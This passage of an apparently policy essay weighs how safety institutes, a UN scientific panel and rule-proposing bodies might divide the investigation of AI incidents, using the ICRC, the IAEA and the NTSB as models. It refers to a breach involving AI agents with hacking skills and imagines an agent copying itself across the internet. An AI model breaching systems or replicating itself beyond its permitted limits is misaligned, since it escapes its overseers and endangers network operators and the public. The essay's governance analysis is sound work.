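In the landmine campaign, the ICRC itself collected the medical evidence, commissioned the military study and called for the ban. The safety institutes are the only candidate with strong access to evidence, but they are weak on neutrality, independence and freedom to call for a rule. The obvious alternative is to divide the work, with the institutes testing models, a scientific panel assessing the results and another body calling for rules.

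Part of this division arose unplanned after the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood investigated, and the UN Panel assessed what they and the companies had published. Nobody with comparable authority then proposed a rule. An obvious one was a ban on testing agents' hacking skills on computers with any route to the internet, which AISI's own incident would also have supported. Cotra told Axios that the world would not escape the problem without rules that authorities enforced "uniformly and fairly", but a researcher at a small organisation cannot put a proposal before governments as the ICRC can.

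The example also shows that when bodies divide the work, limits on one body's evidence carry over to the next. OpenAI chose the week that METR and Redwood would study, and the UN Panel relied partly on their findings. A panel that reads an institute's report sees only what the company let the institute see, however independent the panel's members are. The panel should therefore be able to send two or three of its members to read the original evidence under a promise of confidentiality.

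#### Does access compromise neutrality?

Investigators who need a company to allow future visits have a reason to be polite about what they found. METR and Redwood said they were grateful to OpenAI for its help, and grateful investigators might soften their wording without noticing. AISI faced this problem more directly when it investigated its own incident.

Other organisations have managed this conflict. ICRC delegates have visited prisons for generations and still depend on the jailers to let them return. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and PassBlue (2026) argues that Washington and Moscow accepted such an agency because each preferred to see what the other was doing. In both cases the terms are public and apply to more than one side. AISI mostly gets early access to American models, and Britain has offered to share what it learns with "middle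 powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). None of these countries is a rival of the United States the way China is. Having access to only one side probably damages neutrality more than having access at all.

Keeping the assessor separate helps somewhat. A panel that has never asked OpenAI for a favour can criticise both the company and the people who tested its models. It would also more easily notice that an investigation had left out the month before the breach.

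#### Would calling for rules discredit an assessor?

Bengio has argued that recommendations would politicise the UN Panel's work, and the Panel's mandate already requires it to be non-prescriptive. Once scientists campaign for a treaty, opponents can say those scientists chose their evidence to support it.

But staying silent on policy protects an assessor less than defenders of silence suppose. The UN's own news service described the September brief as a call for safeguards, although the Panel had recommended none. The climate chapter in the American judges' manual gave an account of the science, and critics still got it removed. The ICRC kept working with armies after telling them to give up a weapon. These cases therefore support a modest version of the objection, which is that an assessor should publish its evidence and methods before anyone calls for a rule, and that different people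 should write the assessment and sign the call.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a related separation of roles before the Panel took its present form. Experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the reports, and a separate advisory council would approve the slate of experts. Working groups could release ad hoc reports as preliminary drafts. The UN did something similar when it published an unedited brief, but it has no separate body to turn findings into proposals.

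#### Would anyone be responsible?

When several bodies each do part of a job, each can say that the missing part belonged to someone else, whereas a single body with a duty to investigate would at least know that it had failed. METR did not study the June alert because OpenAI had excluded that period's staff decisions from METR's task. The UN Panel could not compel anyone to explain those decisions. In Britain, a minister spoke, but the institute that might have had evidence published nothing.

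Arnold and Llerena point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand documents and witnesses. It can recommend new rules but not impose them. The transportation department, which includes the aviation regulator, must normally respond within 90 days and explain any rejection. The board has kept a good reputation for decades, but it works within one country, under one legislature. No comparable authority exists over both the United States and China, and neither country is likely to create one soon.

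The duty to answer is easier to copy than the power to compel evidence. Governments could agree that a panel must say within 60 days whether an institute's finding points to a wider danger, and that they will then reply publicly to any rule that a third body proposes. Each organisation would have a deadline, and the public could see if it missed one. Governments already have enough power to act. In June 2026 an American directive made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days, and Tucker and colleagues criticised it for relying on executive discretion rather than a legal process. A published finding would have given other countries a basis for judging that decision.

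A 60-day deadline would be useless if an agent were copying itself across the internet. The institute or company that saw it first should be free to warn network operators and foreign governments at once, without waiting for a panel to agree on what the event means. The cryptography warnings show why the wording should be prepared in advance, because the NSA signed two statements on the same day that Reuters could not reconcile.
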